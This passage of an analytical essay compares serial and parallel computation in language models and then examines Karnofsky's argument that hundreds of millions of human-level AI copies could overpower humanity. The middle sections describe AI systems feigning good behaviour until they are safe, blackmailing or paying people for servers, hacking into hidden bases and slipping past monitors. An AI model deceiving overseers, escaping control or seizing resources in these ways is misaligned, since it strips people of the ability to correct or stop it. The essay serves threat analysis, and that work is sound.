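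Developers fix the number of layers when they design the model. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 96, close to Feldman and Ballard's hundred steps. The match is a coincidence, since a layer contains several operations and a neuron does something different. But a brain recognizing something at a glance and a transformer processing a single token both perform many operations in parallel and relatively few steps in sequence.

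A brain follows one chain of thought, while a language model can follow many at once by running as multiple copies, each writing one token at a time. The chips that run the model have to fetch its weights, the billions of numbers set in training, from memory for every token. They can use each fetched weight for hundreds of separate conversations at the same time, so an extra copy adds little expense until the hardware is full. According to AISafety.info, the computing power needed to train a model is enough to run huge numbers of copies of it afterwards.

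### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Five cups of different colours stand in a row, and someone reads out a list of swaps, such as first and third, then second and fifth. A person would work out where each cup ends up by following the swaps in order. A parallel method combines the swaps in pairs, since two swaps in a row amount to one rearrangement. A thousand swaps become 500 rearrangements, then 250, and after ten rounds only one is left. In general, *n* swaps take about log₂ *n* rounds.

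That is far fewer than *n*, but it grows with the length of the list, while the number of layers stays the same. If each layer can do only a fixed number of rounds, the model can't solve the problem this way for a long enough list before it writes its first token.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) turned this intuition into a theorem. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, provided that it has a fixed number of layers and that the number of bits in each number it calculates with grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits can solve it with constant depth and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. The circuits may use AND, OR and NOT gates, as well as majority gates, which output 1 if most of their inputs are 1. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in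 Uniform TC⁰*, showed that the limit still holds when the model calculates with far more precise numbers than any practical system would use.

The cup problem is probably outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved this. The theorem is also about inputs of unlimited length. If each round of pairing took one layer, 96 layers would be enough for 2⁹⁶ swaps, more than any computer could store. The theorem therefore can't explain why a particular model fails on a list of 50 swaps. The model may not have learned the pairing method.

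### What written steps add

A chain of thought, the text a model writes before it gives its answer, lets the computation continue past the last layer. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. Let *n* be the length of the input, *t*(*n*) the number of tokens the model may write before answering, and CoT(*t*(*n*)) the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can then solve. They proved that

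TIME(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ CoT(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ SPACE(*t*(*n*) + log *n*)

TIME stands for the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a step-by-step computer, can solve within a given number of steps. SPACE stands for those it can solve within a given amount of memory. A transformer that writes *t* tokens can solve any problem that a Turing machine solves in *t* steps, because it can imitate those steps by using the tokens as a record of the machine's state. In the other direction, an ordinary computer provably needs at most about *t*(*n*)² + *n*² steps to do the same work as the transformer, ignoring logarithmic factors, where *n* is the length of the input and *t*(*n*) is the number of tokens the transformer writes.

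The results for different lengths of reasoning are:

| Tokens written before the answer | Problems the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems that need very little memory |
| About *n* | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the cup problem, and possibly more |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

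*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a review of such results, gives a stricter limit for the second row. A model with the kind of attention that real models use and the same limit on precision stays within TC⁰ even with about log *n* tokens of reasoning. In theory, then, a few words of reasoning add almost nothing to what the model can compute, though a long chain adds a lot.

The first half of the formula depends on an idealised transformer in which each attention head gives equal weight to the positions it selects and ignores the rest, no token can attend to itself, and each layer can rescale a chosen part of its input instead of all of it. The upper limits hold without these three assumptions, but both halves assume that precision grows only logarithmically.

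*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) proves a related result for transformers that compute with numbers of constant precision. If a circuit with a polynomial number of gates, *T*(*n*), solves a problem, then a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it by writing *T*(*n*) tokens. The lists of numbers that represent its tokens need to grow only in proportion to log *n*.

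These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, not that training will produce them. A polynomial number of tokens can also take impractically long to write. If a model writes 100 tokens per second and the input length *n* is 1,000 tokens, a method that needs *n*² tokens takes just under three hours, and one that needs *n*³ takes almost four months.

A model can also add serial steps without writing anything, by running its layers several times before it produces a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that such looped models can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds. Looping would make AI systems harder to monitor, because people can read a written chain of reasoning but not the numbers inside a loop.

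### Problems that resist extra workers

The pairing trick made the cup problem parallel, though it had looked serial. For some other problems, nobody has found such a trick. One is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a circuit given its inputs and a diagram of its logic gates. The obvious method is to work through the gates in order, since each may need the results of earlier ones.

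The circuit value problem is P-complete, which means that any problem in P can be quickly translated into it. A fast parallel method for it would therefore give one for every problem in P. "Fast" here means that the number of rounds grows only like a power of log *n*, with a polynomial number of processors. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though no one has proved this, so they call P-complete problems inherently serial.

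Long simulations often have the same character. Billiard balls and walls can be arranged so that the collisions carry out any computation, so a general shortcut for predicting where the balls will be after a million collisions would also be a shortcut through any computation. Some special cases do have shortcuts. An astronomer can calculate where a single planet circling a star will be in a thousand years without tracing each orbit.

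More copies of a model can replace serial steps by guessing their outcomes. If a process has 20 steps with two possible outcomes each, about a million copies can each check a different sequence of outcomes, and one of them will have the right sequence. But each further step doubles the number of copies needed, so 40 steps would require about a trillion.

Experiments can also be run in series or in parallel. A chemist who wants to improve a reaction might choose the best of four temperatures on Monday, the best of four catalysts on Tuesday and the best of four solvents on Wednesday. With enough equipment, she could try all 64 combinations on Monday, but with ten such choices she would need more than a million runs. It is usually cheaper to use each result to choose the next experiment, but she then has to wait for each reaction to finish, and extra staff cannot speed it up.

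In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that progress in much of what people want from AI, including reasoning, decision-making and simulating changing systems, requires more serial steps, not just more parallel computing. They compare easy Sudoku puzzles, in which a solver can fill many blanks independently, with hard ones, in which each blank depends on the others.

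In one experiment, models given the same total number of tokens did better on four mathematics benchmarks when they wrote one long chain of reasoning than when they answered several times and chose the most common answer. In another, a network controlling a simulated human body improved more when its designers doubled its depth than when they made it 16 times as wide.

A system can also take many steps without doing much serial work. Diffusion models, which produce images or text by gradually removing noise, may run for hundreds of rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that if the network inside such a model is limited to TC⁰, the whole model is too, even with infinitely many rounds. The proof assumes a well-trained network and an output of fixed size.

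The hypothesis is plausible, but the theorems make the evidence for it look stronger than it is. Inherent seriality is a property of a problem's hardest cases at unlimited size, and Liu and colleagues accept that a parallel method may solve most practical cases, or come close enough. Their Sudoku example is also imperfect, because large Sudoku puzzles have no known polynomial-time method. The solver's main difficulty may therefore be the number of possibilities, which extra workers can divide among themselves. Moreover, the comparison with one long chain uses copies that all do the same work and only vote, so it gives little evidence about copies that split up a problem and share their results. Measurements on large groups of agents test that more directly.

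### Amdahl's law

Most real jobs are partly serial. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the serial part limits what extra processors can achieve. Suppose one worker needs one unit of time for the whole job, and a share *s* of it is serial. The serial part takes *s* however many workers there are. If *n* workers divide the rest evenly, it takes (1 − *s*)/*n*. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new one:

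*S*(*n*) = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

As *n* grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up approaches 1/*s* but never reaches it.

For example, suppose translating a book takes one person 100 hours. The first five go into settling the terminology and style, and the chapters can then go to different translators. With 1,000 translators the chapters take 5.7 minutes, but the whole job still takes just over five hours. The speed-up is 1/(0.05 + 0.95/1,000), or about 19.6, and no number of translators can bring it to 20. The last column of this table shows what happens if every translator also works ten times as fast:

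| Workers | Speed-up at normal speed | Speed-up if each is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 69 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 168 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 196 |
| 10,000 | 19.96 | 199.6 |

Going from 1,000 translators to 10,000 saves about five minutes, while making the original 1,000 ten times as fast saves over four and a half hours.

The law overstates the benefit of extra workers because it ignores the time they spend explaining things to one another and fixing clashes. It can also understate the benefit, because a better method may reduce the serial share, as pairing did for the cups. Cutting that share from 5% to 1% of the job raises the maximum speedup from 20 times to 100 times. Nobody can measure the serial share in advance for an open-ended job such as designing a weapon, so the law is more useful for explaining why extra workers stop helping than for predicting when they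 will stop.

Amdahl's formula also assumes that the job stays the same size. But workers can take on separate tasks, like the clerks who each settled their own insurance claims. If 5% of the work of breaking into a bank is serial, 1,000 copies of an AI system can break into one bank at most 19.6 times as fast as one copy can, but they can attack 1,000 banks in the time one copy takes to attack one. The limit is therefore much more reassuring to one bank's security staff, who want time to react, than to a government that has to protect all the banks.

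### What a faster mind gains

Greater speed also shortens the serial part of a job. *On the potential of superfast minds* quotes Bostrom's example of an emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a human brain, running at 10,000 times human speed. It would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day, since a thousand years divided by a million is just under nine hours.

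This holds for work that consists only of thinking. Suppose a doctorate takes a person four years, and 10% of that time is waiting for cell cultures to grow and equipment to arrive. The emulation finishes the rest in about three hours, but the waiting still takes 146 days, so the overall speed-up is about 10 instead of 10,000. This is Amdahl's formula again, with waiting as the part that doesn't shrink. If waiting took up 1% of the time, the doctorate would take about 15 days.

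A fast mind could reduce the waiting somewhat by planning its experiments more carefully, replacing some with simulations or working on other projects in the meantime. Working on computers instead of in a laboratory would also help, but networks have delays too. A reply from a distant server may take a tenth of a second, which would feel like 17 minutes to a mind running at 10,000 times human speed. If it had to send 10,000 requests in a row, each depending on the previous reply, it would need about 17 real minutes, however fast it thought.

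AISafety.info notes that a computer needs a million times the computing power per second to do the same computation in a millionth of the time. The same hardware could instead run a million copies of the system at normal speed. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a single fast system can do anything a comparable group can, at least as well, because it can try the group's different approaches one after another. But buying chips to run more copies is usually easier than making one chain of thought run faster.

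Current language models fall far short of Bostrom's figure, even though computer components switch millions of times as fast as neurons. Producing each token takes a long series of operations, and moving the weights out of memory also takes time. A model that writes 100 tokens per second, at about four characters per token, produces 400 characters per second. At one bit per character, that is 40 times the rate of Zheng and Meister's typist. The model may need many more words than she does to reach the same conclusion, or fewer, so it isn't necessarily thinking 40 times as fast.

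Extra speed did nothing for Deep Blue outside chess, so Zheng and Meister go too far in expecting machines to excel at every task people now do simply because computing power keeps doubling. But they also mention that when programs play the strategy game StarCraft against people, the organisers limit the programs to a rate of actions that a human could manage. When both sides wait for the same events, the faster side can think more between events. If the people defending a network meet every half-hour to decide what to do next, an attacker at 10,000 times human speed has the equivalent of 208 days to prepare for each decision. At 40 times human speed, it has 20 hours, or more than two working days.

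## Karnofsky's argument from hundreds of millions of human-level copies

Holden Karnofsky made the fullest case that AI systems could defeat humans by outnumbering them, rather than outthinking them, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog, Cold Takes. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He first summarises the usual story, in which a superintelligent system invents weapons and manipulates people in ways nobody can match. He then argues that systems with roughly human abilities could also win if there were enough of them and they worked together.

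### From one trained system to several hundred million

Karnofsky imagines that around 2036 a company trains the first AI system that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. From there his argument runs:

1. Training the system takes far more computing than running it.
2. The computers that trained it can therefore run several hundred million copies for about a year each.
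3. The copies can earn money, rent or buy more computers, and find ways to run more copies on each one, so their number could grow to billions.
4. If that many copies with human skills coordinated against humanity, they could defeat it.

The argument's first step is that developing an AI system costs more than running a copy of it. This is also true of ordinary software such as Windows, which Microsoft spent a great deal to develop but which costs a customer very little to run. The gap is smaller for AI because every copy needs expensive chips. There is still a gap because a model processes far more text during training than anyone could read in a lifetime, while a copy at work processes only what its task requires.

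Karnofsky gives the numbers for the second step in a footnote. They amount to this formula:

copies = *C* / (*c* × *T*)

*C* is the computation used in training, *c* is the computation one copy needs per second, and *T* is the number of seconds in a year. He assumes 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations per second for each copy. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the result is

10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 317 million

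The 317 million copies would be more than 1,000 times the number of people who worked for Google or Intel, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. This number understates the available labour because copies don't sleep. A copy that runs all 168 hours of the week works as long as 4.2 people with 40-hour jobs, so the copies would match the hours of about 1.3 billion full-time employees.

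The formula spreads the computation over a year, but developers usually train a model in less time. If training took 100 days, the same computers could run nearly 1.2 billion copies at once.

In the last step of his argument, Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks that people would be right to worry about them and that AI copies without bodies would be in much the same position.

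### If an input is wrong by a factor of ten

Both inputs are rough. They come from the researcher Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing transformative AI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain. This table shows the number of copies that could run for a year if either input, or both, were ten times too high or too low:

| Training computation | 10¹³ per second per copy | 10¹⁴ per second per copy | 10¹⁵ per second per copy |
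|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁹ | 317 million | 32 million | 3.2 million |
| 10³⁰ | 3.2 billion | 317 million | 32 million |
| 10³¹ | 32 billion | 3.2 billion | 317 million |

The results differ by a factor of 10,000. Even the smallest, 3.2 million copies, exceeds the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces, but it is far smaller than the human population. If the smallest figure is right, the argument would depend almost entirely on its third step, growth.

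The two inputs are probably related, however. *counting agis*, an essay that compares several estimates of this kind, quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner on the relationship. Under a common rule for dividing training computation between a larger model and more data, the computation needed to run a model grows with the square root of the computation needed to train it. If training takes 100 times as much computation, each copy takes ten times as much to run, so a developer with 100 times as much computation can run ten times as many copies. If human-level AI is harder to train, it would therefore arrive later but in larger numbers.

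The same essay describes how Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, applied this approach to GPT-4. He estimated that OpenAI used 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days to train it, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ per second. At 10¹² operations per token, the same computers could produce three million tokens per second. Davidson counted ten tokens per second as one copy working at human speed, which gave 300,000 copies. But GPT-4 could not do most people's jobs, so these copies would not have been equivalent to 300,000 human workers.

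The computation needed to run a human-level system depends on how much it has to write to match a person's work. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* describes how OpenAI made its models much more capable from 2024 by training them to reason for thousands of tokens before answering. If the first human-level system relied on long reasoning or many parallel attempts, and so needed 1,000 times as much computation per second as Karnofsky assumes, the computers used to train it could run only about 317,000 copies. This is the most serious doubt about the estimate, and a developer could not settle it before building the system.

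### How many agents run in 2026

Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Karnofsky's population is about 10,000 times as large. But the 30,000 includes only agents doing this work on one platform, and Anthropic also runs its models for millions of customers.

Estimates of how many agents the world's computers could run are much closer to Karnofsky's number. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026), Li and Bye of Epoch AI started from projected 2025–2027 shipments of the fast memory that AI chips need, then estimated how many chips this memory allows and how many agents each chip can run. With the most capable models of 2026, the hardware could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once. Running nonstop, these agents would work as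 many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the number of agents rises to 1.9 billion, which Stewart (2026) describes in *The Epoch Brief* as an upper bound.

The market research firm IDC and the Chinese IT company Inspur estimate that the world has 79.4 million active AI agents in 2026 and expect 2.2 billion by 2030, according to WAM's *China's active AI agents projected to reach 197 million by 2030* (2026). An agent that someone uses for ten minutes a day may count as active, so these figures could be much higher than the number of agents running at any moment. Inspur sells servers that agents run on, so it has an interest in a high forecast.

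Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 came from running more agents with the same amount of computing, which is one of the ways Karnofsky expects copies to multiply. If Anthropic's 30,000 agents also increased 4.6-fold every year, they would reach 300 million in about six years, though few growth rates that high last so long.

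Karnofsky's numbers therefore look less fanciful than they did in 2022. But unlike his copies, Epoch's agents run on models that cannot yet do everything a remote worker can, and would be spread across many companies and models, doing unrelated jobs for different customers.

### What copies have that a human population lacks

A country that wants another thousand surgeons has to train them for more than a decade, and some will turn out better than others. A developer with one AI system that can do a job can run a thousand copies as soon as it has enough chips, and every copy will be as good as the first. The developer can also test several versions and copy only the best.

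Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has drawn attention to another advantage: copies can share what they learn directly. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights. If several copies start with the same weights and each studies different material, each can work out how its own weights should change. Averaging the changes and applying the result to every copy gives them all the benefit of material that only one of them has seen. In symbols, *n* copies with weights *w* update them as follows:

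*w* ← *w* − *η* · (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ) / *n*

Moving the first copy's weights in the direction *g*₁ would increase its errors, so subtracting *g*₁ reduces them, and *η* sets the size of the step. Developers already train large models this way, with many chips processing different text at the same time.

People can't do this because no two brains have the same connections. A physicist who has spent ten years on a problem has to explain it in words, and a sentence of 100 characters carries only about 100 bits. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each exchanges up to 16 trillion bits in one update. Most of these bits carry little new information, so the real difference is smaller than these figures suggest, but it is still enormous.

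This kind of sharing works only while the copies' weights stay the same or nearly so, and it requires access to the system that trains them. Developers generally keep a model's weights fixed while customers use it, so copies in use have to pass on discoveries in writing, much as people do, although they can read and write faster. At first, only the developer can use the advantage Hinton describes. Rebellious copies would gain it only if they took over the training system or built their own.

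### A company of copies

Corporations are the nearest existing thing to a large population of human-level minds working together, and they outperform individuals only at work that can be divided. AISafety.info points out that no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute or play great chess at one second per move. Ten thousand average physicists would probably also have failed to invent general relativity, because Einstein's thinking was of a higher quality.

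Copies avoid some of these limits. A company can't hire ten thousand Einsteins, but a developer with one AI system that capable could run ten thousand copies of it. The copies can also work faster than human employees. But if the original could never have the decisive idea, more copies might not help. Naam's analysis of swarms, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, concludes that adding agents has so far increased speed more than the ability to solve harder problems.

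Karnofsky's scenario mostly requires work that can be divided among many copies. They could look for security flaws in millions of computers, trade in many markets or try to recruit thousands of people at the same time, and none of this requires genius. Inventing a new weapon might require genius, and it would also require slow experiments. His case is therefore stronger for infiltration and persuasion than for new military technology, though he relies on both.

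### Turning off the servers

The obvious defence is to switch off the computers. Karnofsky accepts that humans could make things harder for the AI systems by attacking or shutting down the few places where most of the servers are. He thinks AI systems planning a revolt would therefore behave well at first, while people gave them more and more work, and would look for places where nobody could turn them off. He calls such a place an "AI headquarters".

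Karnofsky suggests several ways AI systems could get a safe base. They could persuade, pay or blackmail people into renting property and servers for them, so that everything officially belonged to humans. Or they could find security flaws in a company's servers and make it look as though they were still doing their jobs. Once they had a safe base, they could earn money, develop weapons and break into the computers that control other people's military equipment.

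A large population is hard to hide, however. If one chip performs 10¹⁶ operations per second and uses a kilowatt of electricity, it can run 100 of Karnofsky's copies. Running 300 million copies would then take three million chips and three gigawatts, about the output of three large nuclear reactors. A thousand copies would need only ten chips, which would fit in a rented room, but so few copies would lack the advantage of numbers. The copies can have that advantage only while people keep large data centres running for them, or after they have built their own.

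So the deception has to work on the companies that run those data centres. Raj reports that Anthropic uses an online monitor to check every action by agents on its internal platform before the agent carries it out. The system also flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people see about 50 of them. An agent would struggle to get a forbidden action past such a monitor every time, but if the monitor failed, humans would know little about what was happening. The problem is worse in Karnofsky's scenario, because the AIs deceiving people include most of the systems that people would turn to for help.

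Karnofsky also considers a cautious world in which people let human-level AI use only a small part of the world's computers. He thinks this could be even more dangerous, because a single escaped system would face little competition for the rest. It could break into some servers, make a few copies of itself and recruit people to rent more servers, and to outsiders this might look like an ordinary trading firm. But the system would have to get past the restrictions before it could grow, and in a cautious world the owners of large data centres would have reason to check who was renting them.

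Karnofsky expects people to see some warning signs, but doubts they could stop a revolt in time. Civil wars also have warning signs, and people still go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance to win together.

### Finding work for 300 million copies

Brian Elliott, a former Google and Slack executive who advises companies on the future of work, has learned to run no more than two or three AI agents at once because supervising more is too mentally taxing (Clark, 2026, *Should bosses be paid less for managing AI bots?*). If each person could supervise three copies, 300 million copies would need 100 million human supervisors.

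Copies could supervise one another instead. With three subordinates per manager, a third of the 300 million would be managers, and a message from the top would pass through about 17 levels. With ten subordinates, a tenth would be managers, and there would be about eight levels. Some work, such as watching a city through a million cameras, needs hardly any management. A laboratory with a thousand scientists needs much more, because the scientists have to do things in the right order and avoid undoing one another's work.

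A small experiment suggests that agents can organise some research themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic gave nine agents an open-ended problem in AI safety and a shared forum for their findings. The agents closed 97% of the target performance gap in 800 hours of combined work, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The comparison is less impressive because the agents worked perhaps ten times as many hours, and the experiment involved far fewer agents than the 300 million in Karnofsky's argument.

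The copies must also earn more than they cost. At 2021 prices, a dollar bought roughly 10¹⁷ operations, so running one of Karnofsky's copies for a year would have cost about $31,500, or $3.60 an hour. Many people's work is worth far more than that, and computing has become cheaper since. But hundreds of millions of copies offering the same services would push down the price of that work, and many products still need factories, safety trials or official approval before anyone can sell them.

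Li and Bye see the same uncertainty in the real market. If the leading AI companies' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach an annual rate of about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But if only a fifth of the planned computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion. Unless demand grows even faster than it has, there could be a glut of agents. That would make it harder for the copies in Karnofsky's scenario to earn money, but it would also leave computers idle and cheap for them to rent.

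However, an attack would not require useful work for all 300 million copies. If 1% found something harmful to do, there would be three million attackers. The difficulty of using so many workers is a stronger objection to the explosive growth in Karnofsky's third step than to the danger from the copies that already exist.

### The same mistakes 300 million times

Because copies are identical, they also tend to make the same mistakes. Understanding AI warns that swarms may be prone to groupthink. Suppose that *n* copies estimate how long guards will take to reach a building, and someone averages their answers. If the correlation between the errors of any two copies is *ρ*, the average is only as reliable as the average of

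*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates. As *n* grows, this number approaches 1/*ρ*. With a correlation of 0.2, 300 million copies are worth no more than five independent judges.

Defenders could exploit the copies' shared weights. A trick that fools one copy will probably fool many others, and a method that detects one copy will probably detect the rest. Different instructions, tools and information can make copies behave differently, but they don't remove a mistake that comes from the weights.

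Shared errors matter less when the copies can check their results. If they are trying the combinations of a lock, for example, one success is enough for all of them. Shared errors matter most for plans the copies cannot test in advance, such as a revolt against humanity. If the copies all overestimated their chances, they might attack too early, which would harm people but also reveal the danger while people could still respond.

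### Why would the copies act together?

Another objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so rival systems will keep one another in check. Karnofsky accepts this reply to many stories about new weapons, but he thinks it fails if AI systems have different goals from humans and are willing to cooperate against them, because humans would then face the combined strength of all AI systems.

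This answer depends on the systems cooperating across company and national borders, and Karnofsky does not argue that they would. He asks readers to assume that people build systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and he leaves the reasons to later essays. He argues only that AI systems could succeed if they tried this. He thinks even this is worrying, since very few things in the world could destroy civilisation if they "tried".

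Identical copies might find it easier to cooperate than people do, because each can predict what the others will do. But identical copies can still have conflicting goals. If each copy wants only to finish its own user's task, copies with different users may compete for computing time or work against each other, just as two identical misers would compete to own the same gold coin. Copies have a reason to help one another if they all want the world to be a certain way, as two identical environmentalists do when they want to save the same forest.

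Systems from different developers would also need to find one another and agree on how to share what they won, without their owners noticing. Competition between states could make this harder. But a government that feared losing to a rival might also rush through safety checks, put AI systems in charge of weapons and house them in protected sites with their own power supply, which would give them something close to Karnofsky's AI headquarters.

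Since 2022, evidence has emerged that AI agents can coordinate without anyone telling them to. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message one another, and hundreds of its agents worked together in the attack on Hugging Face. But those agents did not share a plan to defeat humanity, so Karnofsky's premise still needs an argument about what AI systems will want.

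### How long would AI stay at the human level?

Some people think Karnofsky's scenario would last only very briefly, because AI would pass quickly through the human range. They argue that skilled people are nowhere near the limit of what a mind could do, so there is no reason for progress to slow at their level. Karnofsky's own numbers partly support this, since hundreds of millions of copies could work on AI research as well as on making money, and might soon design something far better than themselves.

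Past experience suggests that AI can take years to pass through the human range of ability at a task. Chess programs took about thirty years to go from beating amateurs to beating the world champion, and language models have improved gradually at programming over several years. But AI abilities improve unevenly, so there might never be a population of copies that are human-level in every respect.

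*Counting AGIs* lists five things that could keep AI near the human level for years. Progress might plateau, governments might order a pause, or a war over Taiwan might cut off the chip supply. Developers might also hold back out of caution, or each new generation might take a long time to train. The essay presents a long period near the human level as a distinct possibility, not as the most likely outcome.

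If the stage lasted only a few months, the greatest danger would soon come from systems smarter than people, and Karnofsky's scenario would matter mainly because it led to them. A stage lasting several years would give people more time to learn. Researchers disagree about how much this would help, since a system that behaves well when it has no chance of success may behave differently when it has one. The copies would also have more time to multiply. If the capacity to run agents kept growing 4.6-fold a year, almost 100 times as many copies could run after three years.

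## What ten thousand agents added on one mathematical problem

Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies are hypothetical, but on 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. The problem is whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time.

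Since 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for an answer either way. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents proved that a flow can break down. In their example, a fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches into a thin thread and spins ever faster, while its total energy stays finite. A smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the institute's wording of the problem allows. If the proof is correct, it settles the prize question, but not whether a flow can break down without an outside force.

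### The state of the proof

GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours rewriting the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The check is likely to catch any error in the reasoning, but people still have to confirm that the Lean version states the right problem. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned little from it because the 166-page manuscript was so hard to read.

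The proof was probably right as of late September 2026, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that the Clay institute had not accepted it in the days after the announcement. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

### How much credit the numbers deserve

If 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take a single agent a century. They wrote about 130 billion tokens. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried that week would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens for Navier–Stokes would have cost about $6.5 million. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*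 (2026).

The agents also sent 2.7 million messages, roughly one per agent every 20 minutes. Between messages, the average agent wrote nearly 50,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel, so the agents worked mostly alone.

The effort did not isolate the effect of adding more agents, because OpenAI's researchers changed several other things along the way. They asked some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that flows can break down. Meanwhile, a group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours, showing that the flow of a fluid without viscosity (internal friction) can break down even with no outside force. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this new proof. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's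 best ideas and pass them on. Partway through, they also switched to a version of the model that had been trained further.

Noam Brown, who leads OpenAI's public discussion of agents that work together, credits the result mainly to the underlying model, which OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said, according to Understanding AI. He also said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well as 10,000, but OpenAI has not tested this because running thousands of agents is so expensive.

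Brown has spent years working on cooperation between AI systems, so his modesty about what it contributed is fairly credible, although OpenAI also gains if people are impressed by its new model. The result on fluids without viscosity supports him, because it took about 5,000 hours of agents' work, less than 1% of what Navier–Stokes took. However, OpenAI had chosen it as an easier problem.

However, it is hard to divide credit between the model's ability and the number of agents when the result may have needed both. A weaker model might have failed with any number of agents, and a single copy of the new model might have taken years to succeed. Brown's figure is an informed opinion about one case. Measuring the effect of adding agents requires running the same model on the same task with different numbers of them.

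### More agents or more time

Anthropic compared different numbers of agents for the system card of Claude Opus 5.5, the report on the model's abilities and risks. According to Understanding AI, the largest improvement came between one agent and ten, and further agents added much less. When the teams had two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. On these tasks, going from 10 agents to 100 mainly produced the same result sooner. This comparison between teams doesn't show that a single agent would also have caught up.

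A fair test of one agent against a team also has to consider how much computing each uses. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* describes an earlier Anthropic system in which several agents did research together. The system beat a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on Anthropic's own test, but it used 3.75 times as many tokens. Some of the gain may have come from the extra computing, which a single agent could have used as well.

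*Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) compares a single agent with a team at equal cost on two tasks that involve making software run faster. On one task, after spending $300 each, the single agent made the program 1.65 times as fast and the team made it 2.13 times as fast. On the other, both gained about 5% after spending $200 each, but the team took about 8 hours and the single agent took 20.

Teams can also be slower than one agent. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild 200 programs from a working copy and its documentation, without seeing the code. Teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents scored higher than a single agent, but they cost three to seven times as much and took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long. A lead agent had to hand out the work, often wait for it, and fit the pieces together.

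The benefit of extra agents also depended on their task. Adding agents to explore how the original program behaved kept improving the result, since one could test its file formats while another tested its error messages. Having more than four agents write code brought little benefit, because they split the program into more files for the lead agent to combine.

### Work that divides and work that does not

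In the broadest comparison, a group led by Google researchers tested 260 combinations of model, task and way of organising agents (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*). They used models from three companies and six sets of tasks, and gave teams and single agents the same instructions, tools and total computing. Depending on the team, agents worked separately, talked to one another, reported to a coordinator, or both talked to one another and reported to a coordinator.

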